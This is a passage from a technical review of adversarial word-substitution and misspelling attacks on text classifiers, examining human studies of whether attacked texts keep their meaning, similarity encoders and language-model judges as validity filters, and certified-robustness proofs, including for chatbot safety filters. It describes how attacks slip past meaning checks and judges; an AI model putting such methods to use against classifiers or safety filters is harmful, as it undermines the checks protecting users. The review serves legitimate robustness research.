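In the survey, readers gave the expected label to 84% to 88% of texts from each of the four attacks that use counter-fitted vectors, and none of these rates differed significantly from the rate for the original texts. The rates for the other five attacks were 55% to 75%, and all differed significantly from the originals. Readers labelled only about 90 to 200 texts from each of the first four attacks, too few to rank them.

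Sentence encoders helped much less. Of the three attacks that rely on USE without a word-vector test, BERT-Attack has by far the loosest threshold, yet it kept both label and meaning better than BAE and CLARE. TextFooler combines USE with word vectors and kept the label no better than IGA, FGA and the Kuleshov attack, which don't use a sentence encoder. TextAttack's versions of BAE and TextFooler would have skipped the sentence test for some of the shorter reviews, so the survey isn't a pure test of USE. But a sentence test that skips short texts also does nothing to preserve their label or meaning.

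The source of the candidate words seems to matter more than the threshold. The Kuleshov attack sets no distance limit on single words, but it preserved the label just as well as attacks that set one.

The advantage of counter-fitting may be largely confined to sentiment. Counter-fitting is designed to push antonyms apart, and swapping "good" for "bad" is the most direct way to reverse a review, but a news story's topic rarely depends on antonyms. In the CLARE paper's human evaluation on AG News, judges assigned the correct topic to CLARE's texts almost as often as to TextFooler's.

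Readers found texts from BAE and CLARE less suspicious than TextFooler's and saw fewer new grammatical errors in them. Both attacks use a masked language model, which is good at finding words that fit. But readers recovered the original sentiment only 55% of the time, in a two-class task where guessing would be right half the time.

### The 90% of invalid texts behind AdvGLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied a range of attacks to GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, and kept only the altered texts that passed several filters as a benchmark called AdvGLUE. According to the abstract, around 90% of the attacks' output either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. The body of the paper doesn't support that claim, because people never saw most of the rejected texts.

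For attacks on words, the filtering had two stages:

- An automatic stage kept a text only if it fooled all three of the models used to build the benchmark and had no more than 15% of its words changed. This removed 60% to 80% of the texts.
- Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text. It stayed in only if at least four agreed and the majority chose the original label. Of the texts that reached this stage, about 30% to 40% failed for lack of agreement and 20% to 30% because the label had changed.

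If the automatic stage removes 70 of 100 altered texts, people see the other 30. They disagree about 10 or 11 of these and give a new label to 7 or 8, which leaves about 12. The overall rejection rate is 88%, but people reject only about 18 of the 30 texts they see, or 60%.

Even the 60% figure needs careful interpretation. The first filter removes texts that fool only one of the three models, though these may preserve their meaning perfectly. It may also favour invalid texts, because all three models should change their answers if an alteration turns praise into criticism. The limit on changed words has the opposite effect. About one in ten unaltered texts would also miss the four votes required at the human stage if each worker labels an ordinary review correctly 89% of the time, as in the survey, and the workers err independently. The workers were also choosing labels, so the result doesn't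 measure whether the texts kept their meaning.

Agreement levels before filtering are more informative. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. TextBugger, which misspells words instead of replacing them, is a useful comparison.

| Attack | Film reviews (SST-2): success before and after filtering | Agreement before filtering | Entailment (MultiNLI): success before and after filtering | Agreement before filtering |
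|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.4% → 9.0% | 0.20 | 61.5% → 1.6% | 0.24 |
| BERT-Attack | 39.8% → 4.0% | 0.24 | 65.0% → 2.6% | 0.32 |
| TextBugger | 88.1% → 8.9% | 0.50 | 69.4% → 8.9% | 0.53 |

People agreed much more about misspelled texts than about texts with replaced words. A reader can recover "foolish" from "fo01ish" but can't tell from a text which word a supposed synonym replaced. On entailment, where a small shift in meaning can change the answer, over five times as many of TextBugger's attacks as TextFooler's survived the filtering.

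### Where the figure of 56.5% comes from

In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) say they study misspellings instead of word replacements because it is difficult to replace words and preserve meaning. Part of their evidence is a report that 56.5% of the attacks from Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) changed the meaning of the sentence. *TextGrad*, the paper that introduced the attack, doesn't measure meaning.

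Hou and colleagues took 100 film-review sentences that both TextGrad and BAE had attacked successfully. Four annotators labelled the 200 altered versions as positive or negative without seeing the official label. On average, their answers matched it for 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.75% of BAE's. The label therefore changed in 56.5% of judgments of TextGrad's texts. The share of texts that changed in meaning could well be higher, as TextFooler's results in the survey suggest.

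There are only two classes, so a reader who rejects the original label agrees with the fooled classifier. The annotators therefore agreed with the classifier more often than with the original label, even though TextGrad applies several of the usual tests. It replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, leaves stopwords alone, removes antonyms listed in WordNet and searches for texts with low perplexity. Its texts had an average perplexity of 266, against 431 for TextFooler's on the same dataset.

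The study is small, and Hou and colleagues call it preliminary. It has no ratings of the unaltered sentences, and sentences on which two attacks both succeed may be unusually easy to reverse. In three studies of sentiment, readers gave BAE's texts the original label 84% to 85% of the time in the paper that introduced BAE, 55% in the survey and 40% in this study. Part of the difference is probably because TextAttack's version of BAE lacks the original program's antonym filter.

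### Smaller checks, from 7% to 85%

The CheckThat! Lab, a research competition, asked teams in 2024 to fool misinformation classifiers without changing what a message says. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), one team reports that human judges found only 11% of its texts had kept their meaning. The texts had done much better on an automatic similarity score. The team points out that the texts averaged six sentences and that the judges rated each text as a whole, so one altered sentence could make an otherwise intact text fail.

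Another entrant did worse. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that 7% of its texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The paper attributes the changed meanings to the masked language model and much of the nonsense to the attack deleting words. Nearly all the rated texts came from attacks on a classifier trained to resist them, which probably made more drastic changes necessary.

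*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) takes a model that paraphrases sentences and trains it further to fool a classifier of financial news. Before this training, the paraphrases kept the original label in every case that people checked, but they seldom fooled the classifier. The training reduced this to 59% of cases, compared with 50% for the most successful older attack.

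*PromptRobust* (2023), which altered the instructions given to large language models, is the favourable exception. Five volunteers compared altered instructions with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable. The team had tuned each attack's settings to preserve meaning, which may well have helped, and there are fewer ways to distort an instruction such as "classify this review" than the review itself. The sample was only 100 instructions, spread over several kinds of attack, including misspellings. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* notes that human checks have no standard settings, and that results depend on the judges' instructions, their strictness and the dataset. A percentage from one study is therefore most useful for comparing the attacks within it.

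## Attempts at better validity tests: trained encoders, combined filters and language-model judges

Because USE can score an antonym as high as a synonym, raising the similarity threshold removes good changes along with bad ones. Since 2022, researchers have tried replacing the encoder, combining it with other constraints, restricting attacks to small misspellings, and asking a language model whether two texts mean the same thing.

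### An encoder made of classifiers

Herel and colleagues built their encoder from text classifiers. A classifier trained to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews has to treat "good" and "bad" differently, even though the two words appear in similar contexts. The encoder, called SPE, runs a sentence S through seven small classifiers, takes the vector that each one computes on the way to its answer, and averages them:

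e(S) = (e₁(S) + … + e₇(S)) / 7.

The test averages each text's vectors from seven classifiers, and an altered text passes if the cosine between its average vector and the original's exceeds 0.95. The classifiers were trained on film reviews, Yelp reviews, emotional messages, two entailment datasets, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and questions from a programming site. Averaging is an odd way to combine them, because nothing makes a given coordinate represent the same thing in separately trained classifiers.

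The paper illustrates the improvement with two changes to "This movie is so good":

| New last word | USE cosine | SPE cosine |
|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| tasty | 0.89 | 0.95 |

SPE clearly separates the antonym, which USE doesn't. But calling a film "tasty" is different from calling it good, even though both words are favourable, which is what a sentiment classifier learns to detect. SPE therefore seems closer to testing whether a change preserves the label than whether it preserves the meaning. None of its seven training tasks depends much on distinguishing "Monday" from "Thursday".

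To choose the seven classifiers, Herel and colleagues trained more than 40 and compared combinations of them on 400 altered sentences that people had rated for a study by Morris and colleagues. Those ratings can't also serve as an independent test of SPE. There are over 18 million ways to choose seven classifiers from 40, so even a partial search may find a set that fits the ratings partly by luck.

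Herel and colleagues provide better evidence from a new human study, in which they ran TextFooler with three similarity tests. Five annotators rated whether up to 100 altered texts per combination were similar in meaning to the originals, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"). A text counted as valid if its average rating was at least 2.5. The shares judged valid below are calculated from the paper's success rates before and after this human check.

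| Dataset | Success with USE | Judged valid | Success with BERTScore | Judged valid | Success with SPE | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 27% | 64.2% | 29% | 68.3% | 45% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% | 39% | 65.8% | 57% | 65.6% | 70% |
| MR (film reviews) | 96.4% | 43% | 92.7% | 42% | 89.0% | 69% |
| Yelp | 90.5% | 8% | 89.8% | 8% | 87.4% | 42% |

The rate of valid attacks is the success rate multiplied by the valid share. On Yelp, it was 36.7% with SPE and 7.2% with USE, a fivefold gain. On the other datasets, SPE's rate was 1.5 to 1.7 times that of USE. The Yelp result is the least reliable guide to new material because one of SPE's classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews. Another was trained on film reviews much like MR's. The tweets are a fairer test, and SPE also did better on them.

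Still, between 30% and 58% of the texts that passed SPE failed the human check. The check was also fairly lenient, since an average of 2.5 lies halfway between "disagree" and "agree". Morris and colleagues had asked for an average of "agree". The abstract says that up to 70% of the examples from existing attacks should be discarded, but 70% is closer to the average for USE, and the figure on Yelp was 92%.

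SPE's advantage is less clear in TextFooler-Adjusted, which also has a strict word-vector threshold. This attack succeeded on 8% to 13% of texts with SPE, 2% to 6% with BERTScore and at most 3% with USE. But on three of the four datasets, annotators accepted a larger share of the texts that had passed BERTScore than of those that had passed SPE, although they rated as few as 23 of the BERTScore texts.

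These results also bear on whether the 0.98 threshold in TextFooler-Adjusted was calibrated on USE or on a BERT encoder. With USE, the attack succeeded on only 0.3% of MR sentences in Herel and colleagues' tests, compared with 10.6% in Morris and colleagues'. The two teams attacked different classifiers, but if Herel and colleagues kept it at 0.98, such a large gap suggests that the threshold was calibrated on BERT and is much stricter on USE.

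### Combining similarity with a limit on changed words

PromptAttack, which Xu, Kong and colleagues introduced in *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (2023), has a language model alter a text and keeps the result only if the share of changed words is low enough and the BERTScore is high enough. These two checks partly measure the same thing, because unchanged words match perfectly or almost perfectly in BERTScore. A text with few changes therefore tends to score highly whatever the new words mean.

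A 15% cap on changed words, as in AdvGLUE, allows an attack to replace three words in a 20-word review. Replacing just one can change the meaning, for example by turning a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one. The filter therefore relies on BERTScore to detect changes in meaning. In the study by Herel and colleagues, BERTScore did better than USE with TextFooler on only one of four datasets.

In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attack sentiment classifiers for Bangla by paraphrasing a text, translating it into English and back, or replacing individual words. An altered text must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original according to LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder, and the word-replacement attack may change at most 20% of the words. They don't explain how they chose 0.7. They describe their attacks as meaning-preserving but concede that LaBSE can overrate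 the similarity of very short Bangla texts and that no annotators have checked the results.

In one of the paper's short examples, a comment that roughly means "yes, completely gone" became "it's completely fine", and the classifier's answer changed from negative to positive. Ahmed and colleagues count this as a success, though they acknowledge that the meaning changed. In another, "in a word, extraordinary" became "it's unbelievable", and the answer changed from positive to neutral. They say the meaning stayed intact, but "unbelievable" can express doubt as well as praise.

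It's also unclear where the threshold applies. The paper's definition of a valid attack includes it, but the pseudocode for the three attacks contains no similarity check.

### A few character edits and no new words

Abad Rocamora and colleagues limit attacks to a few character edits instead of measuring similarity of meaning. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, and they allow one or two edits in training and up to five in tests. They study CLIP, a pair of encoders that gives images and captions comparable vectors. Some image generators use CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts.

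Even a one-character edit can turn one word into another. In experiments on an image generator, "bear" became "beer" and "stop sign" became "shop sign". The generator correctly drew the new object, so the attack exposed no error. The researchers therefore adopted a rule from earlier work by Chanakya and colleagues, which forbids edits that create new English words. Under this rule, "stop sign" became "scop sign", which most readers would still understand.

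The paper gives direct evidence that such a rule matters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained CLIP's text encoder to give an altered caption nearly the same vector as the original. Without the rule, this training teaches the encoder to ignore the difference between "bear" and "beer". At the strongest training setting with one edit, the model's accuracy at classifying ordinary images fell from 74.7% to 65.5% without the rule and to 72.6% with it. With two edits, accuracy fell to 53.3% without the rule and 70.5% with it.

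The rule slightly reduced the gain in robustness. After training with one edit, accuracy on attacked AG News texts was 63.2% with the rule and 66.3% without it. But the attacks in this test could create new words, so some of the altered texts may have been invalid.

The rule depends on a dictionary, which can be missing real words. In the constrained attacks, "grass" still became "grads" and "surf board" became "smurf board". Abad Rocamora and colleagues found such cases by looking through the captions, but they don't report how many of the constrained captions kept their meaning.

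There is a further problem in how the paper turns the rule into an algorithm. The text forbids new English words, but the algorithm counts them. It accepts an edit from S to S′ if

number of English words in S > number of English words in S′.

This correctly rejects "beer" for "bear", because the count stays the same. But deleting one space from the invented caption "The bus is now here" gives "The bus is nowhere". Two English words have become one, so the count falls and the algorithm accepts the edit, even though the edit reverses the meaning. The rule as worded would reject it because "nowhere" is a new word.

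The wording also has a gap. Digits aren't English words, so it would allow a clock showing "3:15" to become one showing "8:15". But the algorithm rejects that edit because the word count doesn't fall.

Both versions also allow edits that leave the meaning uncertain. "The shop is noq open" contains no new English word, but a reader can't tell whether "noq" stands for "now" or "not". Character edits are easy to list, but any proof of robustness over them may include some that don't preserve meaning. The rule is also far from complete, since it excludes nearly all synonyms and paraphrases.

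### Language models as judges

The available measurements of language-model judges are less encouraging than the good reason to expect them to outperform sentence encoders, which is that a language model can process two texts together and follow instructions about which differences matter, while an encoder has to compress each text into a vector separately.

Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA*, attacked models that find an object in an image from a written query. The paraphrased query should refer to the same object but make the model mark the wrong part of the image. They tried two language models as judges of whether a paraphrase was valid, with different instructions. The simplest instructions required a yes-or-no answer. The more detailed versions included ten examples and a scale from 1 to 5, and only a score of 5 counted as valid.

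They also tested two filters. One rejected any change to capital letters or final punctuation. The other required a cosine similarity of at least 0.825 between embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a recent text encoder. They compared the verdicts with their own labels for 310 pairs. Precision is again the share of accepted pairs that were valid, and recall is the share of valid pairs that were accepted.

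| Judge and instructions | Filters | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, yes or no | None | 48% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B, best scale with examples | None | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen3-32B, best scale with examples | Both | 67% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, yes or no | None | 63% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, yes or no | Both | 80% | 60% |

The reported recall figures all match fractions of 111, which implies that 111 of the 310 pairs were valid. The test in the third row would therefore have accepted 94 valid pairs and 46 invalid ones. Zinkovich and colleagues chose this combination because it had the highest F1, a score that balances precision and recall, at 0.749. Accepting every pair would have scored 0.53. For an attack, precision arguably matters more than recall, because each wrongly accepted text can count as an error by the model under attack. By that standard, the last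 row is better, although it discards 40% of the valid paraphrases.

These figures may understate how well the judges recognise meaning. The human labels also treated a changed capital letter or a missing full stop as invalid, and the language models often missed such details. Part of the improvement from the filters is therefore unrelated to meaning, and the paper's main comparison doesn't separate the two filters. The sample was also deliberately difficult. It included 60 paraphrases at least twice as long as the original, because the judges tended to overrate long ones.

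Zinkovich and colleagues chose the instructions and the cosine threshold using the same 310 pairs, so the combination would probably do somewhat worse on new pairs from the same attacks. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.825 gave the same F1, and they picked 0.825 for its slightly higher precision.

The judges had particular trouble with paraphrases that resembled riddles. One replaced "the sauce" with "the component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish", followed by a vague description of something fluid on the plate. Another replaced "the youngest person" with the person who would stand nearest the beginning of a line arranged in order of birth. The paper criticises this version as indirect and wordy, but it also reverses the meaning, which is worse, since the first person in order of birth is the oldest.

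SPARTA's method of selecting paraphrases can make such errors more common in the final results than among all the paraphrases that passed the test. For each query, it keeps the accepted paraphrase that most harms the model's answer. A paraphrase that describes a different person is likely to be chosen, because a model that interprets it correctly will mark a different part of the image. Zinkovich and colleagues report success rates of up to 69% when they combine all their attacks, counting any relative loss of accuracy of at least 10% as a success. If a third of those successes were invalid, the rate would be about 46%.

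Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Scalars*, built a collection of 16,000 human-written texts and machine rewrites to test detectors of machine-written text. They audited 2,000 of the pairs using BERTScore and ratings from GPT-4o. Across the 36 rewriting methods, BERTScore ranged from 0.751 to 0.982, and GPT-4o's ratings of how well the rewrites preserved meaning ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5. Three people also examined 300 pairs, and the paper reports that at least 92% of the rewrites were "fluent and topically faithful".

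Being fluent and on topic is a much weaker standard than having the same meaning, since a favourable film review and a hostile one can both meet it. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, but they were answering an easier question than GPT-4o was, so their agreement doesn't validate its answers. The paper doesn't compare GPT-4o's ratings with the annotators' judgments. This matters less for testing a detector, because a machine's rewrite is still machine-written even if it changes the meaning. The audit is therefore reasonable for its purpose, but it doesn't justify using GPT-4o as a judge in attacks on sentiment or entailment.

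A language model can do well as a judge in easier conditions. In *Sentence Smith*, a model selected the altered sentences, and human checks almost always confirmed its verdicts. The conditions were easier because nobody had searched for sentences that would fool the model, and the test kept only its most confident verdicts.

An attack tries many candidates, which makes even a small error rate costly. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of invalid texts, and an attack submits 30 invalid texts that would change the classifier's answer. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one text gets through is

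1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79.

Real errors aren't independent, since a language-model judge that misclassifies one riddle will probably misclassify similar ones. That can lower the chance for some texts, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. Morris called the same problem in sentence encoders a second-order adversarial example.

A language-model judge may well be a better test than a cosine threshold, but an attack can fool it too. These studies used Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B and GPT-4o as judges, and the strongest models of 2026 may make fewer errors. To measure their error rate, researchers would need people to label the texts that an attack finally selects, because a judge can be much more accurate on ordinary paraphrases than on those texts.

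## Why a similarity threshold is not a sound specification for a proof of robustness

A failed attack proves little about a classifier, because a better search might have succeeded. A proof of robustness, also called a certificate, rules out every error of a given kind. It establishes that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in A(x),

where F is the classifier and A(x) is the set of texts that the attacker may make from x. Nobody can prove a claim about every member of a set without an exact definition of the set. The proof covers nothing outside A(x), and it covers everything inside, including any texts that don't mean what x means. The mathematics can therefore be faultless and still prove the wrong claim.

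### A fixed list of substitutes for each word

Jia and colleagues trained the first classifiers with a proof of robustness to every combination of allowed word substitutions. They gave each word of a text a list containing the word itself and its allowed substitutes. A(x) is the set of all texts that you can make by choosing one word from each list. The substitutes follow the genetic attack: up to 8 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, within a distance limit. If each word in a 20-word text has 8 substitutes, there are nine choices per word, and the number of texts is

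9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

A program that checked a million of these versions per second would need about 385,000 years. IMDB film reviews are longer, and the median review has about 10³¹ allowed versions.

The genetic attack had no such fixed set. It looked up neighbours and language-model scores in the current altered text, so one replacement could permit or forbid another, and it could replace the same word several times. Jia and colleagues instead compared every substitute with the original text and let each word change only once. They also replaced the attack's language-model ranking with a fixed limit, and kept a substitute w only if

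log P(passage with w) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5.

The passage runs from six words before the replaced word to six words after it, and its other words are unchanged. A program can therefore compute every list in advance, and the choice at one position never affects the choices at another. But the language model never scores two replacements together, so two words that each fit the original sentence may clash.

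### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, a method from image classification, to avoid checking the texts one by one. For each position in the text, the method records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate across the vectors of all the allowed words. These ranges form a box that contains every allowed word's vector. The method then calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer of the network could produce from inputs in the box, and uses those as the input ranges for the next layer. If every output in the final range gives the correct class, the network classifies every allowed text correctly.

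For example, suppose each word has two coordinates, a and b. An invented classifier adds up a − b over all the words and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. The text is "great plot", and each word has one substitute:

| Word | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| fine | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| plot | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| story | 0 | 1 | −1 |

For the first position, a lies between 2 and 3 and b between 0 and 1, so a − b lies between 1 and 3. For the second position, a − b lies between −1 and 0. The total therefore lies between 0 and 3. The method can't certify the text because this lower bound isn't above zero, even though the four possible texts all score 1 or 2. The bound is too low because the box for "great" and "fine" also contains the point (2, 1), which belongs to neither word.

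These errors may stop the method from certifying a text on which the classifier is robust, but they never lead it to certify one on which the classifier isn't. The bounds can still be too loose to be useful, so Jia and colleagues trained their classifiers to minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. They also let training adjust the word vectors to make the boxes tighter. Without that adjustment, they could certify at most 52.2% of their development reviews.

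The table gives their results on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews for which the method proves that the classifier correctly classifies the original and every allowed version. A CNN is a network that processes text in short, overlapping stretches.

| Classifier and training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary training | 7.9% | 0.1% |
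| CNN, with randomly altered texts added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN, trained on the bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM, trained on the bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The attack gives an upper limit on the true figure, because a better search might find more errors, and the proof gives a lower limit. For the CNN trained on the bounds, the two limits are less than a point apart, which is far more precise than any attack could be on its own. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over 3 hours. However, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

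The method also works poorly on larger models. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too loose to certify anything for BERT. That paper's own method certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews and 90.6% of Yelp reviews. Better proof methods can certify more texts, but they don't make the allowed substitutions closer in meaning.

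### What the word lists let in and leave out

The appendix to Jia and colleagues' paper contains randomly chosen texts that the genetic attack found using only the substitutions the paper allows. In one, "I ca n't wait till this comes out on DVD" became "I could n't wait unless this comes out on DVD". In others, "badly written" became "desperately written", and songs that had "marred" a film now "tempered" it. These substitutions change the meaning but not the overall verdict of each review, so it is still right to require the same answer from the model when certifying sentiment classification.

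In entailment tasks, a word substitution can more easily change the correct label. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of replacing "good" with "best", which can change whether one sentence follows from another. If a premise describes a good cook, it doesn't follow that she is the best cook. If the allowed substitutions for a hypothesis include a word that changes the correct label, a classifier certified on that hypothesis provably mislabels some of the allowed versions. Jia and colleagues certified 72.7% of their entailment examples with their best model, but nobody has measured how many of those certificates cover a version whose correct label is different.

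The lists also contain no substitutes for 24,389 of the 50,000 words with counter-fitted vectors, because those words have no neighbours within the limit. The attacker therefore can't replace them. Jia and colleagues recognised a related problem: a classifier could reach a high certified accuracy by relying on words outside this vocabulary, which a real attacker could replace but the attacker in the proof can't. They therefore deleted all such words before classifying a review. But they kept the words inside the vocabulary that have no neighbours, although a classifier has the same incentive to rely on those.

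Jia and colleagues also tried grouping all words connected by a chain of neighbours. One group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". If every substitution preserved meaning exactly, a chain of substitutions would too. So either some substitution between "good" and "bad" changes the meaning, or small shifts add up along the chain.

The chain of neighbours from "good" to "bad" also limits what anyone could prove about robustness. Suppose a classifier were certified robust to every substitution in the neighbour lists, for every sentence of the form "The film was ___". No step along the chain could change its answer, so it would give the same answer for "good" and "bad". A classifier that distinguishes the two must therefore fail to be robust somewhere along the chain, unless the language-model rule breaks the chain. Jia and colleagues avoid this contradiction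 because they certify individual test reviews rather than every possible text.

A similar effect may have harmed SAFER, an older method that classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote. SAFER gained some robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 96% to 82%. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* attributes this loss to random substitutions that connect many unrelated words.

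### Regions of vectors and the sentences inside them

Other proofs start from a region of vectors instead of a list of words. Casadio and colleagues survey nine earlier deterministic methods, four of which verify a ball of radius ε around a vector, regardless of which texts lie inside it. They studied this approach with sentence encoders. A small classifier assigns a class to each sentence's vector, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the classifier assigns the same class everywhere in a region around that vector.

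The encoder maps sentences to vectors but can't map vectors back to sentences. A region contains infinitely many vectors, most of which don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can list the sentences that fall inside it. Casadio and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap, a term they also use when an encoder places sentences with different meanings close together.

This produces a region quite different from the boxes that Jia and colleagues used. Their boxes also contain extra vectors, but only as a side effect of the calculation. The certificate still covers a known set of texts, and the extra vectors just make it harder to prove. For Casadio and colleagues, the box itself is the specification. They want it to contain unlisted sentences so that the proof covers new ways of asking the same question, but some of those sentences may be different questions.

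They tested two classifiers meant to act as safety filters, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one for medical queries. Around each relevant training sentence they drew either a cube extending ε from the sentence's vector along each dimension, or a box just large enough to hold the sentence and several altered versions. They made the altered versions by changing words in the machine questions and by having a language model rewrite the medical queries. They then measured the share of regions that a verifier could prove robust, and the share of a large set of altered sentences that fell inside at least one region.

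| Region | Machine questions: regions proved | Altered sentences inside | Medical queries: regions proved | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 1.8% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around altered versions | 11.7% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| Same box, classifier trained on such boxes | 45.1% | 47.7% | 82.2% | 28.7% |

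The figures in the first row come from a less precise verifier than the others, so the true shares may be higher. Even so, the smallest cubes are easy to prove robust but nearly useless, because for medical queries they contained only 10 of 11,209 altered sentences. Boxes shaped by real alterations did better than cubes of similar volume, which is good evidence that using knowledge of language to shape the region improves it.

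The share of sentences inside the regions overstates how many a proof covers, because it counts sentences in every region, whether or not the verifier proved it. A single large box around all the machine questions scored 50.9% on this measure, although the verifier couldn't prove it. If the altered sentences are spread evenly over the boxes in the last row, only about 22% of those for machine questions and 24% of those for medical queries lie in a proved box. The programs that generated the test sentences also used many of the kinds of alteration that shaped the boxes, so sentences from real users may well fall inside less often.

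Casadio and colleagues also report that their boxes cover a tiny fraction of the space that the training sentences occupy, about 6 × 10⁻²³ for machine questions. This makes the 47.7% sound more remarkable than it is, because the space has 30 dimensions and a box's share of the volume shrinks very quickly as dimensions are added. A single box 18% as wide as the whole space in each direction would cover about the same fraction.

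### When a proved region contains the wrong sentences

A proved region can contain sentences of the wrong class because the encoder may place an unrelated sentence there, or because the program that altered the original may have changed its meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, an open chatbot, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the listener is human. If the region includes this sentence, the verifier can still validly prove that the classifier will always treat it as a question about identity.

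Their word-level alterations include adding "not", as in "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" This changes the literal question, but a chatbot should still give the same disclosure. They did not add negation to medical queries, because "no pain when straightening knee" might not belong in the same class as "pain when straightening knee". A rule for altering sentences can therefore preserve the label in one task and not in another.

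One proposal for removing bad alterations is to check samples by hand and filter the rest by cosine similarity and ROUGE-N, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. Filtering reduced the volume of the boxes built from these sentences by several orders of magnitude. But the filter tests only the sentences themselves, while each box also covers everything between them. A cosine filter can also let antonyms through.

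Training a classifier to give one answer throughout such boxes may have made it less accurate. With the largest encoder tested, this training raised the share of machine questions that the classifier caught from 87.3% to 99.8%, but lowered the share of its positive answers that were correct from 96.7% to 60.2%. With a much smaller encoder, whose boxes were smaller by more than 50 orders of magnitude, the share of correct positive answers fell only from 95.7% to 85.0%. The steeper fall with the largest encoder would be expected if the larger boxes contained many sentences of the other class, although the training could also have made the classifier more likely to answer "yes" in general.

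How much this matters depends on the class. If a harmless sentence falls inside a region that is supposed to contain only dangerous requests, the filter blocks it, which is a nuisance. The error is more serious when a dangerous sentence falls inside a region that is supposed to contain only safe requests, because the proof then guarantees that the filter will let it through.

### A similarity threshold as the definition of the set

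If the encoder and ε are fixed, a similarity threshold exactly defines the set of texts x′ whose similarity to x is at least ε, so the objection to it is not that it's vague.

If the classifier reads the encoder's own vectors, and these have length 1, the threshold defines another region in the embedding space. A minimum cosine of 0.98 allows every vector of length 1 within a distance of √(2 − 1.96) = 0.2 from the original, so the embedding gap applies in full. If the classifier reads the words directly, as BERT does, verification is even harder. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words. The verifier would have to analyze two networks at once to determine which of these strings pass the encoder's test and how the classifier labels them.

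A set of texts defined by a similarity threshold would include some whose meaning has changed. Morris's "Two women are standing down", for example, had a USE cosine similarity of 0.93 to the original hypothesis about two men sitting. A certificate for a threshold of 0.9 would require the classifier to answer "entailment" for both, so a classifier that correctly changes its answer couldn't get the certificate. An attack that uses such a text unfairly counts a correct answer as an error, but training for the certificate does more harm because it teaches the classifier to give the wrong answer.

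The set of texts above a similarity threshold would also leave out valid paraphrases, so the certificate would not cover them. Frias found that encoders often score a faithful restatement lower than a copy with one word changed to reverse the meaning. An attacker who rewrites the sentence from scratch could therefore produce a valid paraphrase outside the set, which even a strong proof would not cover.

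*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes this point about propaganda. Influence campaigns paraphrase claims, add new captions and reuse authentic material in misleading contexts. *SoK* accepts that proofs over word substitutions are a real advance on proofs over small numerical changes. But when someone reuses a genuine photograph or quotation, the item doesn't change, so no limit on changes to it can help. *SoK* argues for specifications that relate a claim to its evidence and context, and calls this "a specification problem before it is a verification problem".

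Raising ε makes this second fault worse. When the required cosine similarity is 1, almost no text except the original qualifies, so the certificate is sound but covers almost no changes to the text.

### Why a small error rate is not small enough

A constraint's errors add up over many candidates, just as a language-model judge's do. If only 2% of the candidates that pass change the meaning, and an attack examines 500 of them, the chance that at least one is wrong, assuming independent errors, is

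1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996.

On average, ten will be invalid. Because the attack selects candidates that change the classifier's answer, the share of invalid texts among its successes can be far higher than 2%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the 500 candidates fall into 20 groups, and the model is either right on every member of a group or wrong on every member, the chance of at least one error is only 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. But an attacker can keep trying other texts until an error turns up.

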